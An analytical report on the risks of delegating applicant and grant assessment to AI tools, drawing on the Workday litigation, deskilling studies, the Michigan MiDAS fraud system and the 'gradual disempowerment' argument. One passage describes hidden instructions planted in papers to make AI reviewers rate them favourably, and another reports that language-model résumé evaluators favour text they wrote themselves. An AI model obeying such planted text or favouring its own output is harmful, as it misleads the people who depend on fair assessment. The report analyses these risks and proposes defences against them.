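Workday's argument that employers used the features in different ways is stronger. Whether Workday was an agent depends on what each employer let the software do, and an employer whose recruiters read every application has delegated much less than one that rejects all low scorers. If Lin accepts this argument, applicants could still rely on the agent theory, but they might have to prove their cases employer by employer, which few could afford.

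No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate. In 2024 Judge Lin had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true, so the ruling establishes only that a provider can be liable if they are. The National Law Review explains that employers also remain liable when a provider does the screening, and must show that a tool with a disparate impact is related to the job and necessary for the business.

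### What to secure by contract

*California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, describes a May 2026 ruling in the Workday case. The judge refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because Workday had no right to obtain the data from them on demand. Yet some customers had told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday. The contract states that the customer owns its content (CDF Labor Law, 2026). An association in that position would own its records but might not be able to produce them. Before signing a contract, it should therefore secure the right to a complete export of every application, score, recommendation and setting, in a form that other software can read, for as long as applicants can sue.

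In the same ruling, the judge held that Workday could keep its bias tests confidential because its lawyers had chosen the data and used the results to give legal advice. A provider's assurance that it tests for bias may therefore be impossible to check. The association needs the right to run its own tests and publish the results. It should also ask the provider for at least one set of tests that lawyers did not commission.

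The provider should have to explain any case within, say, five working days by supplying the data used, the main reasons and at least one counterfactual. The contract should allow the association to pass this explanation on to the applicant, and to give anything the provider considers secret to an authority or court. Otherwise the association could be legally required to give an explanation that the contract forbids it to disclose.

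The association also has to know who chose each setting. Workday stresses that customers configure its features, and a provider could say the same about a cut-off that nobody at the association remembers setting. A log of who made each change would prevent that argument. The provider should tell the association about every default that affects results and get written approval before changing any of them.

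Agreeing on who pays if the tool discriminates is harder, because a deployer would like the provider to pay and providers usually want the opposite. Sheppard reports that Colorado's new law bars contract terms that protect either side from claims over its own discriminatory use of such technology. Even where such terms are lawful, an indemnity only moves the cost. The applicant can still sue the association, and the provider may have gone bankrupt by then. A duty on the provider to help with appeals and lawsuits, by keeping evidence and sending someone who can explain the tool, is probably worth more than an indemnity.

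A small association may lack the bargaining power to get all this. Before it buys, it can at least ask each provider to explain 20 old cases, and choose one that can.

### Who answers for what

The association can now divide responsibility between people who have real authority over each matter. The committee answers for the rules because it votes on them. An officer answers for a refusal only if she had the time and information to judge it, and the tool's named owner answers for any decision that took effect without a proper reading. Somebody who does not report to the owner needs to do the monitoring, since the results may show that the owner should have acted sooner. Any officer may pause the tool, but if a warning arrives and nobody pauses it, the owner has to explain why.

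The outside panel in the table hears appeals and includes non-members of the association, so that refused applicants have a forum too. The grant committee would answer for its own criteria in the same way.

| Matter | Who answers | To whom | What they must be able to show | Possible consequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Criteria | Chair of the membership committee | Members' meeting and outside panel | Reasons for each criterion, and replies to questions raised by appeals | Members replace the chair |
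| Cut-offs | Chair of the membership committee | Members' meeting and outside panel | The vote, and which old results the cut-off would have changed | The committee has to vote again |
| Single decisions | The officer who read the file, or the tool's owner if nobody did | Outside panel | What she read, and why she decided as she did | Reversal, and a search for similar cases |
| Monitoring | An auditor independent of the tool's owner | Membership committee | Audit results, catch rates and figures by group | The committee appoints another auditor |
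| Shutdown | The tool's owner | Membership committee | When each warning arrived and what she did about it | She loses authority over the tool |

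## How unmonitored delegation erodes control, and how to stay able to decide

The association has made the tool's owner accountable for shutting it down, but after some years of use she may find that nobody left can do its work. An organisation can reach this position without deciding to. Its staff forget how to judge cases, while applicants learn what raises a score, often with the help of AI. The committee starts to treat the score as if it were the quality it was meant to measure, and managers cut the posts of people who could have checked it. The evidence is stronger for some of these processes than for others, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the rest.

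### Staff forget how to judge

The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, an examination in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks suspected growths on the screen. From then on, whether an examination used the AI depended on its date. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

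The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they started using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. After they started using it, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without it. The drop was six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference.

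Because the study was observational, something other than AI could have caused the drop. The total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, and Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre (2025), suggested that the extra workload might explain the drop. Budzyń and colleagues explain that Poland had suspended its screening programme, which let the centres take more people from the waiting list, so the patients may have differed too. The researchers also had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that neither the average number of adenomas nor the number of advanced ones fell significantly, which would be surprising if the doctors had really lost skill.

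Another figure in the study supports the same conclusion. With the AI on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, down from 28.4% without it a few months earlier. The difference could be due to chance. But if the AI helps at all, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the doctors may have been more rushed. Either would have lowered the later detection rates both with and without the AI.

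van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter headed *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, accept the finding but dispute its meaning. Doctors practise less whatever a tool does reliably and turn their attention to other parts of the work. On this view, the shift is unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the abilities it needs when the AI is absent or wrong. In a reply to this and other letters, Budzyń and colleagues described their study as a way of generating hypotheses and called for proper trials.

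A later trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they used AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The researchers counted how many of 5,013 colonoscopies led the doctor to find a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
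| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its rate before. The trial could still have missed a modest loss, since the interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about five points.

Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade after doctors stop using AI. That would not help the association much during a breakdown, when its officers would have to judge unaided straight after months of using the tool. Their situation would be closer to that of the Polish doctors. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, treats the Polish result as an early signal, which seems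 about right.

People may also try less hard once they are used to getting help. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some participants an AI assistant for 12 fraction problems, then removed it without warning for the last three. These participants solved 57% of the last three, compared with 74% for those who had worked alone throughout. The way the researchers excluded weak participants may have exaggerated that gap. In a second experiment that corrected the problem, the figures were 71% and 77%. Participants who had asked the AI for answers did worse afterwards than those who had asked for hints, but participants chose how to use the AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. People don't forget fractions in a quarter of an hour, so the experiments are better evidence that help reduces effort than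 that it destroys skill.

The case most like the association's comes from an accounting firm with nearly 1,000 employees. For seven years its accountants used software that automated fixed asset management, which includes calculating how much value a client's buildings and machines lose each year for the accounts and tax. The firm then dropped the software to simplify its IT. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, found that experienced accountants no longer knew how to do the task and had to relearn it by doing it.

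Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe a loop in which staff hand a task to software because it is tedious. They then stop following its steps, stop keeping up with the tax rules and check the results only roughly. As they understand less, they find the task harder to do by hand and rely on the software more. The loop can run for years without workers or managers noticing, because the software keeps producing reports. The researchers drew on 25 interviews with 16 people and did not measure anyone's skill, so the case shows how a firm can lose an ability but not how often firms do.

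Forgetting a skill does no harm if nobody needs it any more, but the association's officers still need theirs because they sign the refusals and hear the objections.

### Applicants learn what raises a score

People change how they present themselves when they know software will judge them. In *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025), candidates presented themselves as more analytical under AI assessment because they believed AI particularly values analytical qualities. An employer could therefore select different people even if that belief is false. If the association wanted practitioners who are good with anxious clients, its applicants might leave out the experience that would show this skill.

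Adaptation can also make a good measure useless. Suppose that 60% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified ones describe their supervised practice in detail, and that the tool rewards this. Of the association's 10,000 applicants, 3,600 qualified and 800 unqualified people do so, so 82% of those who give the details are qualified. A coaching firm then tells applicants what the tool rewards, and the shares rise to 90% and 80%. The details now come from 5,400 qualified and 3,200 unqualified applicants. Only 63% of this group is qualified, hardly more than the 60% among all applicants.

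The tool has not changed, so running a fixed set of old applications through it every week would reveal nothing. Auditors would have to judge a random sample of new ones. They should also ask how applicants are adapting, because some adaptation is welcome. If applicants read the criteria and complete another year of supervised practice, the association has achieved what it wanted.

### AI judges what AI has written

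Many applicants now use a language model to write their applications, which gives some an advantage unrelated to competence. According to *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), language models that evaluate résumés consistently rate those they wrote themselves higher than equivalent résumés written by people. This bias persisted after the researchers controlled for content quality, and was stronger in larger models. An applicant who happened to use the model behind the association's tool could therefore outrank an equally good applicant who wrote her own application. The researchers tested models on their own, and a commercial tool that extracts qualifications before scoring them might show less of this bias.

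Some authors have gone further and put instructions in their papers, invisible to a human reader, that tell AI tools to review them favourably. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported finding 17 such papers. One researcher involved defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who were using AI against the rules. In 2026 the organisers of ICML, a large machine-learning conference, set such a trap themselves and rejected several hundred papers submitted by reviewers they caught.

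The association's grant proposals are open to the same trick, though whether it works depends on the model and on how the software prepares the file. A sensible precaution is to remove any text that a person could not see on the page before the tool reads the file. This does not help if an officer then relies on an AI summary of an AI-written proposal, because nobody has checked the proposal against anything outside it. Phoning a referee does more to restore control than analysing the text again.

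### The score replaces the aim

A measure used to represent an organisation's aim can gradually replace that aim. The best evidence comes from American health care, where Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied software that chose patients for extra support by predicting what their care would cost. Health systems had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Removing the disparity would have raised the proportion of Black patients among those selected automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

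The software predicted costs well, so a check of its accuracy would have found nothing wrong. The mistake was using cost as a measure of need. Outside researchers found this mistake by comparing the scores with another measure of illness, which an organisation can do only if it still collects such a measure.

It is harder to show that an organisation's own aims change to fit its measure. Ji borrows the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between opting for a future and drifting into one through inertia or procedural momentum, and applies it to people and groups whose choices AI systems shape. Ji offers no data, but the argument describes a plausible path for the association. The committee might report a rise in new members' average score from 70 to 74 as an improvement in the profession, when applicants had only got better at writing applications. After a few such reports, a proposal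 to admit people with lower scores would sound like lowering standards.

### Michigan cuts the staff as well

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). It compared what benefit claimants had reported with their employers' records. When the two did not match, it could issue a fraud finding and demand repayment without any employee looking at the case.

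The system often spread a person's earnings evenly over a quarter, much as Robodebt averaged a year's income, so honest reports could look false. It then sent the person a questionnaire, in many cases through an online account they had stopped using when their benefits ended. If they did not answer within ten days, the system treated the discrepancy as fraud. The penalty was four times the disputed sum, plus interest, and the state could take it from their wages and tax refunds.

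Around the time of the launch, the agency cut about a third of its staff. This removed the people who might have noticed that the fraud findings made no sense, and left fewer staff to handle objections. Fully automated fraud findings continued until 2015.

The agency completed its own review in 2017 and concluded that 85% of 40,195 fully automated fraud findings were wrong. An earlier review of 22,427 of them had put the figure at 93%, which most accounts quote. The agency also reviewed 22,589 findings in which an employee was involved, and 44% of those were wrong. The two groups may have contained different kinds of case, so the comparison does not measure the employees' effect. But with 44% of the findings still wrong, employee involvement was not a working safeguard.

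Michigan eventually corrected the system. The state refunded about $21 million by 2017, and lawmakers prohibited fraud findings based solely on a discrepancy found by a computer, so an employee now has to examine the facts. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court allowed claimants to seek damages from the state for violations of their constitutional rights. The state agreed to pay $20 million, and a court gave final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after the automated findings stopped. By then, some of the people accused of fraud had lost their homes or gone bankrupt.

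MiDAS combined bad rules with too few staff, and nobody can say how much damage each did alone. The job cuts best explain why the problem lasted, because an agency that had kept its investigators could have checked a hundred findings against the facts in a couple of weeks.

### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the much larger claim that people could lose control over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power or even misbehaving.

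The argument is that institutions serve people partly because voters, customers and courts deliberately exert some control over them, and partly because institutions need people. A firm needs workers, a government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and an official who finds an order outrageous can refuse to carry it out. If AI does this work more cheaply, competition pushes each institution to replace people, even if its leaders would rather not. Institutions then have less reason to respond to what people want. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue and depend little on their citizens' taxes.

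The usual remedy for a failure in one area is pressure from another, as when the law restrains companies. Kulveit and colleagues think this remedy could fail too, because money from a largely automated economy could influence law and culture. People might eventually be unable to reverse the process.

The association is a small example of this mechanism. While it depends on volunteers from the profession to read applications, it has to listen when they call a criterion foolish, because they can stop reading. Once the tool replaces them, the committee can ignore them without consequence, and they no longer see the applications that would give them grounds to object.

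In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the legal philosopher John Danaher raised a related concern about "algocracy", his term for rule by algorithm, in which software structures and limits how people can take part in decisions. He argued that good results alone do not make public decisions legitimate. The people subject to them must also be able to understand and influence how officials reach them. Systems that collect data without people's knowledge, or reason in ways they cannot follow, undermine that ability. Danaher doubted that people would successfully resist such systems or that keeping humans involved would solve the problem. His concern would remain even if the software served everyone well, whereas Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to expect it to stop doing so.

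Both works are arguments. MiDAS is consistent with them, but one agency's failure is weak evidence about the future of whole societies.

### Can competition, law and elections correct the drift?

One objection is that societies can already correct institutions that go wrong. An employer whose tool rejects good people should lose them to a competitor, a court can strike down an unlawful system, and voters can remove a government that allows one. The Michigan case supports this objection, since lawsuits and legislation ended the practice and led to compensation. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that these remedies worked because people still ran the courts and the legislature.

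Competition protects people least where they cannot go elsewhere. A person claiming unemployment benefit can apply to only one agency. Job applicants can try many employers, but if those employers buy the same tool, as 156 did from pymetrics, much the same model may assess them each time. Elections do not protect applicants to a private association. Law is the most useful of the three, but in Michigan it took years and depended on claimants realising that something was wrong.

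A second objection is that human institutions were never transparent. A hiring manager may not know why she disliked a candidate, and committees have always invented reasons after deciding. Software is in some ways easier to examine, because staff can change one fact in a candidate's file and run the software again, which nobody can do with a manager's judgement. The objection is a good answer to anyone who compares AI with an ideal human process.

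The ability to test software only partly answers the worry about lost control. A single tool makes the same mistake in every similar case, whereas ten officers with different blind spots make different mistakes, and some will argue with each other. Replacing them with a tool also removes people who might object when the committee adopts a foolish rule. Testing protects nobody unless the organisation keeps people who run the tests and can recognise a wrong answer.

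The objections therefore give strong reason to doubt that erosion is inevitable. They are much less reassuring for an individual organisation, which could let its applicants down for years before any correction came from outside.

### What it costs to keep people able to decide

A fallback is a group of people who can take over when the system stops. Paying for one is like paying for insurance. In *Managing the Human Fallback*, Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026) model a firm whose AI outperforms its workers when it functions but sometimes fails. Involving workers lowers output now but preserves the skills they will need when the AI fails. In the model, the firm has less reason to pay for practice when the AI is more reliable, because failure is less likely. Workers may learn most from a system that usually works but occasionally fails, because one that never fails gives them no reason to stay ready.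 Firms may also be reluctant to invest in workers who can take their skills to another employer, although jobs that build skill attract good people.

For the association, let π be the chance of a long stoppage in a given year, G the loss that practised staff would prevent, and K the yearly cost of keeping them practised. The fallback pays if

πG > K.

With one reviewer, the association falls 560 applications behind in a four-week stoppage. If 60% of those applicants are qualified and the delay costs each of them €200, the loss is about €67,000. Reading 40 applications a day at 20 minutes each takes four people working four hours a day, so the association needs three more reviewers. If each of the three reads 50 files a year to stay in practice, at €15 a file, the fallback costs €2,250 a year. It is worthwhile if a four-week stoppage is likely to happen more than about once in 30 years.

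The three can have other jobs at the association, but their managers have to release them when the tool stops. A rehearsal is the best way to find out whether the managers would do so. Switching the tool off for one day each quarter would require about 53 hours of reading a year, and would also show whether the instructions are out of date and whether staff can still find the referees' telephone numbers.

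**Regular decisions without AI.** Software could pick two applications a day at random and hide the tool's score until an officer has decided. That is 500 files a year, or €7,500 of reading time. The same files can serve as the random audit. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend this kind of practice for doctors, and want hospitals to measure performance with and without AI separately. Nobody has shown how much practice is enough. The Polish doctors did 47% of their later colonoscopies without AI, but their detection rate still fell. If AI caused that fall, two files a day may be far too few.

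Singh and colleagues list other ways to keep people involved, such as requiring new staff to handle a minimum number of cases before they get access to AI. The association could require 200 unaided decisions, which would take about 67 hours of reading. This would at least ensure that new officers start with the skill the association wants them to keep.

**Feedback on how people use AI** is cheaper and has better experimental support. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 704 people, most of whom practised fractions with an AI assistant that gave complete answers only on request. Some of them regularly saw a message describing how much help they had asked for and what this meant for their learning. The message roughly halved the odds that they would request a complete answer, and raised the odds of a correct answer in a later test without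 AI by about half. A reward of up to ten points for using less help had no detectable effect. An association could tell each officer every month how often she had formed a view before opening the score. It is unknown whether this works for experienced staff over several years.

**Yearly approval of the criteria.** Once a year, committee members should read some applications without seeing the scores, including applications that were refused, and say whom they would admit before they look at the current criteria. If five members read 30 files each, this takes 50 hours. It helps keep scores from replacing the committee's aims, because members compare the tool's results with their own idea of a good practitioner. The time required may tempt them to approve last year's criteria without reading them. Including two people who did not help choose the tool would make that less likely.

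**Expiry dates for delegation.** The committee's permission for the tool to admit applicants could lapse after two years unless it votes to renew. Supporters of the tool would then have to present evidence for keeping it, instead of doubters having to find evidence against it. Legislatures have used such clauses for decades. In 1976, Colorado passed the first general American "sunset" law, which ends public bodies unless lawmakers renew them. But renewal can become routine. The US Congress repeatedly extended surveillance powers it had made temporary in 2001, before letting some lapse in 2020. An expiry date also gives the committee no real choice if the association has no staffed fallback, because the committee would have to renew whatever the evidence showed.

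**Exit terms with the provider.** Organisations leave their software for ordinary reasons, as the accounting firm did. The association needs the right to export its records, long notice if the provider withdraws the product, and the right to keep using the old tool while staff learn to work without it or with another. The provider will probably charge for these terms.

| Measure | Main process it addresses | Has anyone tested it? |
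| --- | --- | --- |
| Decisions without AI | Loss of skill | Doctors have proposed it, but no trial shows how much is enough |
| Feedback on AI use | Loss of skill | Yes, in a randomised experiment on fractions |
| Staffed fallback | Loss of staff | Only in a theoretical model |
| Yearly approval of criteria | Scores replacing aims | No |
| Expiry dates | Permissions that nobody reconsiders | In legislation, with mixed results, but not for assessment systems |
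| Exit terms | Dependence on one provider | No |

None of these measures stops applicants from adapting to the score or writing with AI. To counter this, the association has to keep changing what it asks for and gather some evidence beyond what applicants write unsupervised, such as a supervised exercise or a conversation with a former supervisor.

The association can test its exit terms at little expense before it needs them. Once a year, it could export 50 files, give them to officers who have no access to the provider's software, and check whether those officers can decide each case and explain their decision.
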